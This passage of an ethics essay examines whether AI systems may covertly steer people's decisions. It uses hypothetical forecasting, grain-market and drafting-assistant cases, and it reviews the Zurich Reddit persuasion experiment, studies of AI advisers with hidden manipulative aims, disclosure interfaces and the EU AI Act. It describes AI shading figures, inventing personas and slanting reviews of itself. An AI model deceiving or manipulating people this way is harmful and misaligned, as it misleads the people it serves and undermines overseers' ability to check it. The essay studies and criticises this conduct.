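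Existing influences also partly cancel each other out. Suppose one lobbyist raises the chance of voting yes to 55 percent for 50 members of the 101-member body, while a rival lowers it to 45 percent for another 50. The remaining member's chance stays at 50 percent, and so does the chance of a yes majority. But an assistant that writes for all 101 members pushes them in the same direction, and if 20 ministries use the same assistant, it may push all of them the same way.

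One lobby may have far more money than its opponent, so its campaign alone could have much the same effect as the assistant. A defender of the assistant could fairly ask why we tolerate the campaign. But the similarity is at least as good a reason to regulate lobbying as to permit the assistant.

### Losing influence without a steerer

People could lose control of their institutions even without deliberate steering. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental AI development could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government to the point of existential catastrophe. This could follow from current trends and incentives, as companies and governments replace people with systems that do the work better, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or openly hostile AI. Institutions could then become less responsive to what people want because they would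 depend less on people.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents. In the farm case, a single service acts intentionally. Many companies could each make a small, open decision to automate and together leave people with little influence. They would resemble the Harmless Torturers, except that the torturers know what they are doing together. Parfit's principle for such groups applies only to people who know the relevant facts and believe that enough others will act the same way. A company that hadn't foreseen the combined effect could therefore plead ignorance, unlike a service that had planned every shaded forecast.

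Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios rely too heavily on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that could slow them down. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, while Jedlička expects conflict as people interpret what is happening, organise and change course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people can choose whether to enter.

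History partly supports his objection, though he says he uses his historical comparisons mainly to illustrate recurring patterns. The objection also applies less to covert steering. Workers can organise against a company that openly replaces them with machines, but farmers can't organise against shading they don't know about. The opposition Jedlička expects could begin only once someone discovered, or at least suspected, the steering.

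Suspicion can also harm institutions that have done nothing wrong. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Honest forecasters could lose their customers in the same way if farmers learned that another service had quietly altered its figures.

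## Can consent make hidden steering acceptable?

People often agree to things that would otherwise wrong them. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest that consent is what separates strenuous exercise from forced labour. If every farmer had agreed to let the service skew their forecasts, they could hardly complain afterwards that it had tricked or used them.

Most accounts of valid consent require information, capacity and voluntariness. The farmer must know what he is agreeing to, be able to understand and weigh it, and agree freely. If he clicks "accept" on forty pages of terms, he probably lacks the information. If his bank lends only to farms that use the service, he may have no real choice. The steerer also can't use steering to get him to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that medical ethicists widely believe manipulation undermines consent, so a slanted consent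 form would undermine the consent it was meant to obtain.

People can consent to having information withheld from them. A patient in a drug trial agrees that she may receive a placebo and that nobody will tell her whether she has. She knows who is withholding this, why, and what her chances are. The farmer, however, can't seem to consent to a particular influence while it stays hidden, because he has to know about it to agree to it. Asking for consent reveals only what the person is asked to agree to, so whether consent can work depends on how much must stay hidden for the steering to succeed.

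### Specific consent

Suppose the service asks a farmer, "May we report 7.8 tonnes this spring, although we expect 8.0?" If he says yes, his consent is valid, but he now knows that the service expects 8.0, so reporting the lower figure won't influence his decision.

Specific consent suits influences that work even when people know about them. The farmer could agree to let the service put the thirsty crop on a separate page, so that ordering its seed takes an extra five minutes. The delay may still put him off.

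### General consent in advance

A farmer could tell an AI service, "Steer me toward saving water, and do not tell me when." He would then know who is steering him and why, but not when or how.

It is hard to say what the farmer has agreed to. He may have imagined well-timed reminders about the aquifer, while the service treated his consent as covering false yield figures. He could prevent this misunderstanding by setting terms: the service may change a figure by at most 0.2 tonnes, may not cost him more than $200 a season, must give him a full record after three years, and must let him cancel. But the limits also tell him roughly how much to add back to the figures. The false figures will work only if he chooses not to correct them, and a farmer that willing to save water could usually just plant something else.

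His consent also covers only him. If 7,000 of the 10,000 farmers sign up, the service has to send two sets of forecasts, and neighbours will compare them. A bank that uses a signed-up farmer's forecast to decide on a loan hasn't consented either.

### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, often called Ulysses contracts, in which they authorise treatment they expect to refuse when they next fall ill.

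In the farm case, the most promising kind of consent is a request from the farmer himself to be misled. Suppose a farmer decided years ago to give up the thirsty crop, but plants it again every spring when he sees a good yield forecast. He asks the service to understate the yield from now on. He understands his weakness and has chosen the remedy himself, so the service can fairly claim to be carrying out his decision.

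Still, the rope held Ulysses even though he could see it. The farmer can probably find a constraint that works openly too. He could sign a contract each winter to deliver a different crop, or ask the service not to show him the old crop's yield, which would deceive nobody because he asked for it to be left out.

The farmer also needs a way to end the arrangement. Suppose the price of the old crop doubles and planting it becomes a good idea. Ulysses's crew could tell when the ship had passed the Sirens, but a farmer who doesn't know which figures are false can't tell whether the service is still protecting him from temptation or is now talking him out of a sensible plan.

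### What people would have agreed to

The operators of a service that never asked farmers for consent may say that the farmers would have agreed if they had understood the situation. Rawls discusses paternalism in similar terms in *A Theory of Justice*. He argues that people choosing principles for their society would want protection for times when they couldn't judge for themselves, so they would let others act on their behalf as they themselves would if they were rational.

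Rawls sets two conditions for intervening on someone's behalf. The person's reason or will must evidently have failed or be absent, and whoever intervenes must follow the principles of justice and what is known of the person's lasting aims. An unconscious patient meets the first condition, but a farmer who has compared prices and disagrees with the service does not.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". A farmer who would have agreed presumably had good reasons, which may support the policy, but the service still doesn't have his permission. Doctors guess what an unconscious patient would want because they can't ask her, but the service could ask the farmer.

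Thaler and Sunstein use a related standard for nudges, which should make people better off, "as judged by themselves". This stops planners from substituting their own goals. A satellite navigation system easily meets the standard because drivers have already chosen where to go. Sunstein admitted in a 2018 article that the standard gives no single answer when people would be content with either of two outcomes, or when the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer.

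Version A of the farm case, in which switching pays the farmer more, could meet the standard for a farmer who mainly wants income but fail it for one who wants to farm as his parents did. A third farmer might grow fond of whatever he plants, in which case the standard gives no answer. Version B saves water for other people, so it fails unless the farmer cares about their water enough to accept the cost. Because the standard concerns results, someone can be better off by his own judgement without having agreed to the method, which is why Sunstein needs separate objections to manipulation.

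*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) sets a more demanding standard for AI that claims to assist people. The AI must help them advance their own life plans while respecting their basic rights. London and Heidari describe a person's freedom as all the ways of living he could achieve with his resources, which include information. On that view, a false forecast deprives the farmer of a resource even if his income rises. They also reject measuring every part of a life on a single scale, so an extra $900 doesn't automatically make up for a lost family tradition.

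### Approval after the fact

Suppose the service discloses everything after ten years, and 70 percent of the farmers it steered say it was right to slant their forecasts. Gerald Dworkin called this kind of approval "future-oriented consent". He was thinking of parents, who bet that their child will one day be glad of the restrictions they impose.

The service had to act before it had the approval, when it could only predict it. The steering may also have produced the approval. Rawls imagines two people of sound mind with different religious beliefs, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterwards, but Rawls says we still may not force the process on them. If later approval were enough, any thorough conversion would be justified.

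Years of steering can change a farmer's answer by changing what he wants. He may also answer differently because he has sold the machinery for his old crop, or because he doesn't want to believe he was fooled for nothing. Farmers who went bankrupt after switching may have moved away, so nobody will ask them.

To find out whether the approval is independent, the service would need a group it had never steered. Suppose it had sent honest forecasts to some farms, chosen at random. It could now tell both groups everything, including the true yields, and ask whether the shading was right. If 70 percent of the steered farmers approve but only 30 percent of the others do, the steering probably produced much of the difference. Some of it might come from real knowledge, since more of the steered farmers have grown the new crop. The service could check this by looking at farmers who switched to the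 new crop after honest forecasts. If only 30 percent of them approve, experience of the crop is unlikely to be the explanation.

The service should also ask separately about the crop and the method of persuasion, because a farmer may be glad he switched crops and still think nobody should have lied to him.

In an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 e-book readers each chose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot, then decided whether to keep it or take a dollar instead. Some chatbots had instructions to promote a randomly chosen fifth of the books. The researchers then explained the experiment, told people which books were promoted, and let them decide again. In the groups with persuasive chatbots, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points. Only about a third had kept it at first,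 so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices, but this is weak evidence of approval. The alternative was a dollar, not another book, so a participant might have kept the promoted book while wishing the chatbot had described the others fairly. Secrecy can't fully explain the change of mind, because the fall was just as large among people who had seen a warning and "Sponsored" labels from the start.

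### When researchers may deceive people

Researchers have long faced studies that would fail if participants knew their purpose. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. US federal rules let a review board waive or alter consent for minimal-risk studies if the research couldn't practicably be done otherwise and participants' rights and welfare wouldn't suffer.

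Two safeguards make up for some of the missing consent. A review board decides in advance whether the study meets the conditions, so the researchers aren't the only ones judging their own study. The researchers debrief participants afterwards, explaining the deception and correcting any false beliefs. The psychologists' code requires this no later than the end of data collection, and participants may then withdraw their data.

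The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller have proposed a further safeguard, authorised deception. Researchers tell people before they join that the study will mislead them about something, without saying what. The consent is general, but its scope is narrow and it has a fixed end. The warning needn't spoil the results. When Martin and Katz (2010) warned volunteers in this way before an experiment on placebo pain relief, the placebo worked about as well as it did without the warning. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception.

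A forecasting service could copy this. It could recruit volunteers for one season, warn them that some figures might be false, have an outside board approve the plan, and compensate anyone who lost money. That might justify an experiment on shading, but not ten years of shading for 10,000 farms, because the service has to debrief the volunteers at some point, and they will then know what to expect.

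### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On 26 April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, told users that researchers from the University of Zurich had been secretly testing AI persuasion on them. Users of the forum post opinions, invite others to argue against them, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

The researchers describe their design in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI-powered accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model picked the best. The researchers assigned posts at random to three kinds of reply:

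| Reply based on | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| The post alone | 17% |
| The post and the author's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| A model trained on comments that had already won deltas | 9% |
| Comparison: human users' direct replies | 3% |

These results are less reliable than they look. The researchers dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061, and they never published a full paper. The most intrusive part of the study, in which another model inferred each poster's personal details from up to 100 earlier posts and comments, raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

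The researchers defended their secrecy by appealing to outcomes. The moderators' post, reprinted in AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), quotes them as saying that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic's "high societal importance" made it crucial to do the study even if it broke the forum's rules. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they added that the study's benefits "substantially outweigh its risks" and that their work could help protect communities from malicious uses of AI.

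The researchers also called the forum "an ethical scenario" because its members ask for arguments against their own views. That comes close to claiming general consent. But the members had asked for arguments in a forum that banned undisclosed AI. They had not agreed to invented testimony either, yet different accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

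The project's own documents treat consent strangely. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions to the model that profiled users, which falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent". Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, quotes the study's planned "ethical guardrails", which grouped comments that disclosed AI authorship with ethically problematic ones.

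The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They complained that the team had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. They also argued that the secrecy was unnecessary, because OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, OpenAI recruited testers to evaluate posts.

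Later work supports the moderators on this point. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave informed consent but weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) studied hidden persuasion through a custom-built chatbot, without entering a community that had banned it. Neither design reproduces a natural debate among strangers, so the Zurich team would have given up some realism by choosing either one. But only that extra realism could count in favour of the secrecy, and it is a much smaller benefit than the knowledge as a whole.

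The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in advance, a spokesperson told 404 Media. It had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully, but the advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but it judged the risks minimal and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the value of the findings. The university later promised stricter review and said that the researchers had themselves decided not to publish.

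Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the team eventually offered a "full and deeply felt apology". It also reports that the university said the researchers were responsible, because the lead researcher had left before the study began. If so, the committee had reviewed a project that the university no longer controlled by the time the study ran.

In an earlier case, reported in 2014, Facebook altered the news feeds of more than 689,000 users to see how this affected their emotions. In its paper, Facebook counted the users' acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent.

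### Who could agree for a market or a public?

The Zurich commission looked for harm to individuals and found little. The moderators objected that such experiments "impact communities, not just individuals". Even members who never interacted with the accounts now have reason to doubt that the moving stories they read are real. Consent from everyone who did interact with them wouldn't have prevented that.

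The moderators could refuse on behalf of the forum, but it is less clear that they could also consent for it. Perhaps they could post a notice that a study involving deception would run for three months, so that members who objected could stay away. People can't avoid a change in the price of grain this way, because it affects growers, millers and everyone who eats bread, including people in countries that import the grain. Requiring all of them to agree would give each one a veto, and no trade association or exchange represents them all.

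A legislature could authorise the steering instead. This wouldn't be consent, since some citizens voted for the losing side and others can't vote, but legislatures authorise many things that individuals haven't agreed to, including some secret ones. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, for example, a minister can issue a warrant to intercept someone's messages, normally with a judicial commissioner's approval. The target doesn't know about the warrant, but the law is public and people can campaign to change it.

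A similar law for steering could name the permitted aims and methods, require independent approval of each operation, and expire unless parliament renewed it. It could also order full publication after a fixed time, with compensation for people who lost out. Such a law would make the power less arbitrary, and arbitrariness was the central issue in the complaint about domination. But unlike interception, hidden steering changes what people do, and that may include how they judge the programme when it comes up for renewal.

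The grain program fits this model best, because only its individual orders need to stay secret, and a public agency could publish them a year later. The forecasts fit it badly, because farmers who knew of the law would distrust low forecasts, and parliament could limit pumping instead.

Later review would be least reliable in the case of the drafting assistant. Suppose parliament lets the assistant slant options papers toward good policies and asks a committee to review the results every five years. The committee would read a briefing on how well the arrangement had worked, and the assistant would probably draft that briefing too, unless the law required someone else to write it.

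## Do people notice AI steering, and does telling them help?

The farm, grain and drafting cases all assume that an AI can steer people's decisions without their noticing. Experiments now offer some evidence on whether it can, and on how people respond when told about the steering. The consequentialist case for secrecy depends on covert steering achieving more than open steering. If people respond in much the same way once they know, the steerer gains little by hiding it.

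### Advisers with a hidden objective

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers. The participants discussed financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. The neutral adviser tried only to benefit the user. The second had a hidden objective to promote an option that wasn't the best one. The third also had a hidden objective, along with a set of established psychological tactics to choose from.

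People who talked to the adviser with only a hidden objective were much more likely than the neutral group to rate the option it promoted above the best one. Their odds of doing so were 5.24 times as high in financial decisions and 5.52 times as high in emotional ones. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so if 20 percent of the neutral group had preferred the promoted option, odds 5.24 times as high would mean about 57 percent of the steered group did. An earlier version of the paper instead counted shifts toward harmful options. In financial decisions, these occurred in 62.3 percent of cases with the hidden objective and 35.8 percent with the neutral adviser. In emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 percent.

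Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the psychological tactics made the adviser more effective overall. The tactics may still help, since the odds ratio for financial decisions was higher with them (7.96) and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. But the result suggests that a company could steer people just by giving an AI a goal, without teaching it any tactics. Sabour and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the decisions were hypothetical, with little at stake.

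An AI's hidden aim can also be good. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask an AI an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six groups, the AI used manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden aim, which was harmful in two groups, such as making the user dependent on the AI, and prosocial in two. Before and after the conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they believed a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

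Giving the AI a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone would shift toward the harmful belief. Across the whole study, ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction, but this average is a poor measure of manipulation because it includes the groups in which the AI had no hidden aim, and people seldom give exactly the same rating twice. The median change was close to zero.

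Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation. The predictions were worst when the AI had a prosocial aim and tailored its replies to the user, with correlations between predicted and actual ratings of 0.18 to 0.34. So the well-meant, personalised steering that defenders of benevolent AI have in mind may be the hardest for an outsider to assess by reading the conversation.

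None of this shows directly whether people notice steering. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They adapted Shen's harmful AI and let 250 people talk to it without any warning. Participants' belief in the harmful statement rose by 15.3 points on average. Afterwards, they rated the AI an average of 5.0 out of 7 for good intentions and 4.3 out of 7 for biased advice. Many therefore seem to have noticed some bias in the advice without concluding that the AI was working against them.

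*The Illusion of Choice* reports the experiment closest to the ministry case, using AI systems that look up documents before answering. The researchers planted misleading sources and instructed the system to reframe the evidence it found. In an artificial task with known right answers, this lowered people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. AI agents deciding on people's behalf also did worse, by up to 28 points. But the ministry papers contain no false statements, and because the experiment combined misleading sources with slanted presentation, it doesn't show what effect the slant would have alone.

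### Open persuasion and how long it lasts

An AI that argues for a policy isn't steering people covertly if they can see what it is arguing for and answer back. The largest recent experiments mostly test this open kind of influence, so they don't directly measure what hidden steering could do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, in conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems changed people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. In a separate test, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

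The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

A persuader who argues openly can still deceive people without their noticing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up. A farmer reading a page of mostly accurate figures would probably also struggle to pick out a false one.

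Most of the effect fades. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. Kalla's eight-week study of stealth persuasion found little effect on political views even with repeated exposure. Laboratory effects like these therefore don't show that an AI could gain lasting control over real decisions.

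But some steering only needs to last until the person acts. A farmer orders seed once a year. If a forecast changes his mind on the day he orders, the effect on the aquifer is the same even if he has changed it back by summer. The service can also send him another forecast the next spring, whereas most participants in these experiments had no reason to keep consulting the persuader.

### Degrees of transparency

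The philosopher Luc Bovens (2009) distinguished between telling people that a government uses a certain type of nudge and making each nudge recognisable. He thought a general announcement was not enough, and asked that "everyone can unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so" (quoted in Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*).

Hansen and Jespersen, who sorted nudges into four types, use a slightly stricter standard. They call a nudge transparent if we can reasonably expect the people it affects to recognise both its purpose and how it works. The words "LOOK RIGHT" painted on a London street meet this standard, because anyone who reads them understands both. Smaller plates in a canteen don't, if diners take less food without noticing that the plates are smaller.

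Bruns and colleagues note that transparency may concern a nudge's existence, source, mechanism or aim. These are the same four things that a steerer can hide, so a notice may reveal one of them and leave the others secret. The forecasting service could be open to very different degrees:

| What the service provides | What a farmer still wouldn't know | Could he correct the figure? |
|---|---|---|
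| A notice that its advice "may encourage water saving" | How it does this, and whether his forecast is affected | No |
| A notice that it lowers some yield figures to save water | Which figures, and by how much | Only by guessing |
| A button that shows its honest estimate | Nothing, if he presses the button | Yes, if he presses it |
| Its honest estimate, printed beside the lower figure | Nothing | Yes |

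The button meets Bovens's standard, because every farmer could find out if he wished. But if few farmers press it, the shading keeps most of its effect. In the earlier invented figures, 3,000 farms switch crops with honest forecasts and 6,000 with shaded ones. If a share *r* of the farmers press the button and then decide as they would have on an honest forecast, 6,000 − 3,000*r* farms switch. If one farmer in ten presses it, 5,700 farms switch, so the service keeps 90 percent of the extra switches. It can still truthfully say that it hid nothing from anyone who pressed the button.

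### Does disclosure destroy the effect?

Bovens suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, a government would have to choose between being open and being effective.

Early experiments suggested that defaults still influence people who have been told about them. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which medical treatments they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. Some options on the form were already selected. The researchers told some people about these defaults beforehand and others afterwards, when they could revise their choices. The defaults still influenced what people chose. In a 2018 laboratory experiment by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues, a default amount led people to give more money to climate protection, even when the researchers disclosed its possible influence,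 its purpose or both.

Later reviews broadly agree. Paunov (2021) reviewed 14 articles containing 87 tests of transparency. Disclosure made the nudge more effective in 33 tests, made no difference in 52 and made it less effective in two. According to a University of Pennsylvania summary, apparently of the same review, only disclosures that explained how the nudge worked seemed to increase its effect significantly. Counting results this way can miss real effects, because a small study may find no difference when there is one.

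The 2025 meta-analysis by Bruns and colleagues avoids this problem by combining effect sizes from 23 publications covering 15,855 people. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23).

It is unclear whether disclosure strengthens nudges. Two corrections for publication bias put the difference between disclosed and covert nudges slightly below zero, while another put it at 0.40. In studies that also included people who received no nudge, disclosed and covert nudges worked equally well. Some disclosures also asked people to help the researchers, which could have raised compliance by itself. Still, the results count against Bovens's suspicion, at least for the nudges researchers have tested.

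Those nudges were rather alike, with defaults accounting for 88 percent of the effects. Almost all the studies involved hypothetical choices or small stakes. Only two effects came from field experiments, both about food, and disclosure made almost no difference in either.

People often stick with a default they know about, which makes sense because accepting it saves effort and they may take it as a recommendation. Accepting it takes no more effort once they learn that someone chose it on purpose, and it may then look more like advice. A shaded forecast, by contrast, works only on farmers who believe the figure. The evidence on defaults therefore can't show that the shading would still work if farmers were told about it.

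It does give the service a better open method to try, which is to preselect a less thirsty crop on its seed order form and tell farmers why. Suppose this raised the number of farms that switch from 3,000 to 5,500. Shading would then add only 500 more, worth $500,000 a season, compared with $3 million when the only alternative was plain advice. If discovery still costs $20 million, secrecy stops paying once the chance of discovery exceeds 2.5 percent a season, down from 15 percent. A consequentialist has to compare covert steering with the best open alternative, and experiments on disclosed defaults suggest that a good one will often exist.

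### Exposing manipulation as it happens

The study by Smith and colleagues is closer to the farm case because its AI tries to mislead people. Besides the 250 people who received no warning, 238 talked to the same AI through DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulation during the conversation. After the AI's third reply, users see a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and small tags mark the replies that use emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When users open a tagged reply, they see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it may be influencing them and which hidden aim it may serve. A summary like a nutrition label tallies the tactics and aims across the whole conversation.

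People who saw these disclosures moved 3.3 points toward the harmful belief, 78 percent less than the 15.3 points people moved without them. Some of the 3.3 points may not be due to the AI, because the researchers offered people topics on which their belief and confidence were low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people give them a second time.

The disclosures lowered average trust in the AI's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7, a drop of 0.84 standard deviations. People's intention to act on the advice fell by less, about half a standard deviation. Some people may have distrusted the AI and still planned to follow some of its advice. The disclosures did not change how confident people felt in their final beliefs.

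The result is strong evidence that specific, well-timed warnings can reduce hidden influence within a single conversation. It doesn't show that people learned to tell good advice from bad, because every participant talked to a manipulative AI and no group saw similar warnings attached to honest advice. If such warnings reduced belief in honest advice just as much, they would be making people more distrustful in general. A forecasting service could then lose its influence after an accusation, true or false.

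Most people didn't confront the AI, even when shown the tags. They went along with the conversation in 40.5 percent of their messages, argued with the content of its advice in 28.4 percent, and challenged its motives in 4.6 percent. People who went along more often also changed their beliefs more. Arguing may protect people from being persuaded, or people who are hard to persuade may just argue more.

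The main obstacle to using DISARM outside the laboratory is that it needs the manipulator's cooperation. The AI in the study wrote a plan before each reply, naming its tactic and hidden aim, and the interface took its warnings from that plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either. Shen and colleagues likewise found that most scores from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or assessing persuasion had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed.

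A farmer therefore couldn't rely on a program like this to protect him from a service that kept its plans secret. A regulator with access to the system might do better. But the interface checks for manipulative language, and "7.8 tonnes per hectare" contains none, so someone would have to compare the published figure with the service's honest estimate.

### When telling people doesn't help

The most obvious problem with notices is that people don't read them. Smith and colleagues tested an early version of DISARM on 12 people, with a panel listing every tactic so far. Participants rarely used the panel and found it overwhelming, so the researchers replaced it with a shorter summary. Warnings that appear too often also become easy to ignore. If a farming service marked every sentence that might affect a decision, the one mark that mattered would be hard to find.

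Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Even a clear label of this kind reveals only the source of the influence, and readers need to know its aim or method to judge whether to discount it.

People who know an adviser's aim may still not know how much to correct for it. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When the researchers disclosed this, those advisers exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration, and did worse than without the disclosure. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later found that disclosure can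 also make people feel pressure to follow advice they distrust.

A farmer who learns that the service "sometimes lowers yields" has the same problem. He may add back 0.1 tonnes when the service took off 0.2, or add back 0.3 and plant too much of the old crop. The service might also take off more because it has warned him.

Disclosure also does little against influences that work even on people who understand them, such as Zaire's baby advertisements or the harsh rule at the top of the ministry's list. Putting the list in a better order would help an official more than explaining what is wrong with the current one.

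Warnings can also keep people in a conversation they ought to leave. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that alerts people to manipulation while implying that it is safe to continue. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the study can't show how many would have left. Many farmers would do best to respond to a warning by finding another forecaster. Disclosure helps much less if there is no other forecaster, or if every forecaster uses the same system.

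### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) sets three main conditions, and a system or its use falls under the ban only if it meets all of them:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. It materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
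3. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to another person or to a group of people.

The shaded forecasts are deceptive, and a false yield figure impairs a farmer's ability to make an informed decision. But in version A the farmer ends up with a higher income, so the service could argue that it does no significant harm. Benign covert steering may therefore fall outside the ban. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices support this reading. In one of their examples, a therapeutic chatbot is allowed to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

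The ban could still cover the forecasts if they harm other people. If the false figures lead the region's only mill to close, the growers who kept the old crop may suffer significant harm, and the article covers harm to people whom the system never influenced. A regulator would have to show that the closure was reasonably likely and that the false figures caused farmers to switch crops. Causation is almost impossible to show for one farmer whose chance of switching rose by one percentage point, but it would be easier to show for the whole group.

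On this point the Act is close to the view that manipulation is wrong only when it does harm. The Market Abuse Regulation covers a narrower field but is stricter, because a false or misleading signal to the market can breach it without proof that anyone lost money.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure even where there is no harm. It has applied since 2 August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*), with a narrow exception for watermarking. Before the exception became final, Garina (2026) wrote in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that providers already on the market might get until 2 December.

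The Commission published its final, non-binding guidelines on the article on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU AI Act* summarises them. Providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, certain texts on matters of public interest, and the use of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. The information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction or exposure. Including it only in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough.

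These duties mostly require disclosure that an AI is involved, but a steerer can hide other things too. A chatbot that gave farmers the shaded figure would have to disclose that it was an AI, but Article 50 would not require it to say that the figure was low or why. A forecast page might not need even that notice, because the Commission's draft guidelines excluded recommender systems and cases in which people merely receive an AI's output, according to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*. The grain program interacts only with a market, so the duty to identify itself in conversation would hardly apply.

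The ministry's options papers would probably be exempt too, because the duty to disclose AI-generated text covers text published to inform the public, and an options paper goes to officials. Even if the ministry later published the paper, it might not need a label. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* explains that no label is necessary when a human has reviewed the text and a named person takes responsibility for it. In the drafting case, that person could be the official whose judgement the assistant had slanted.
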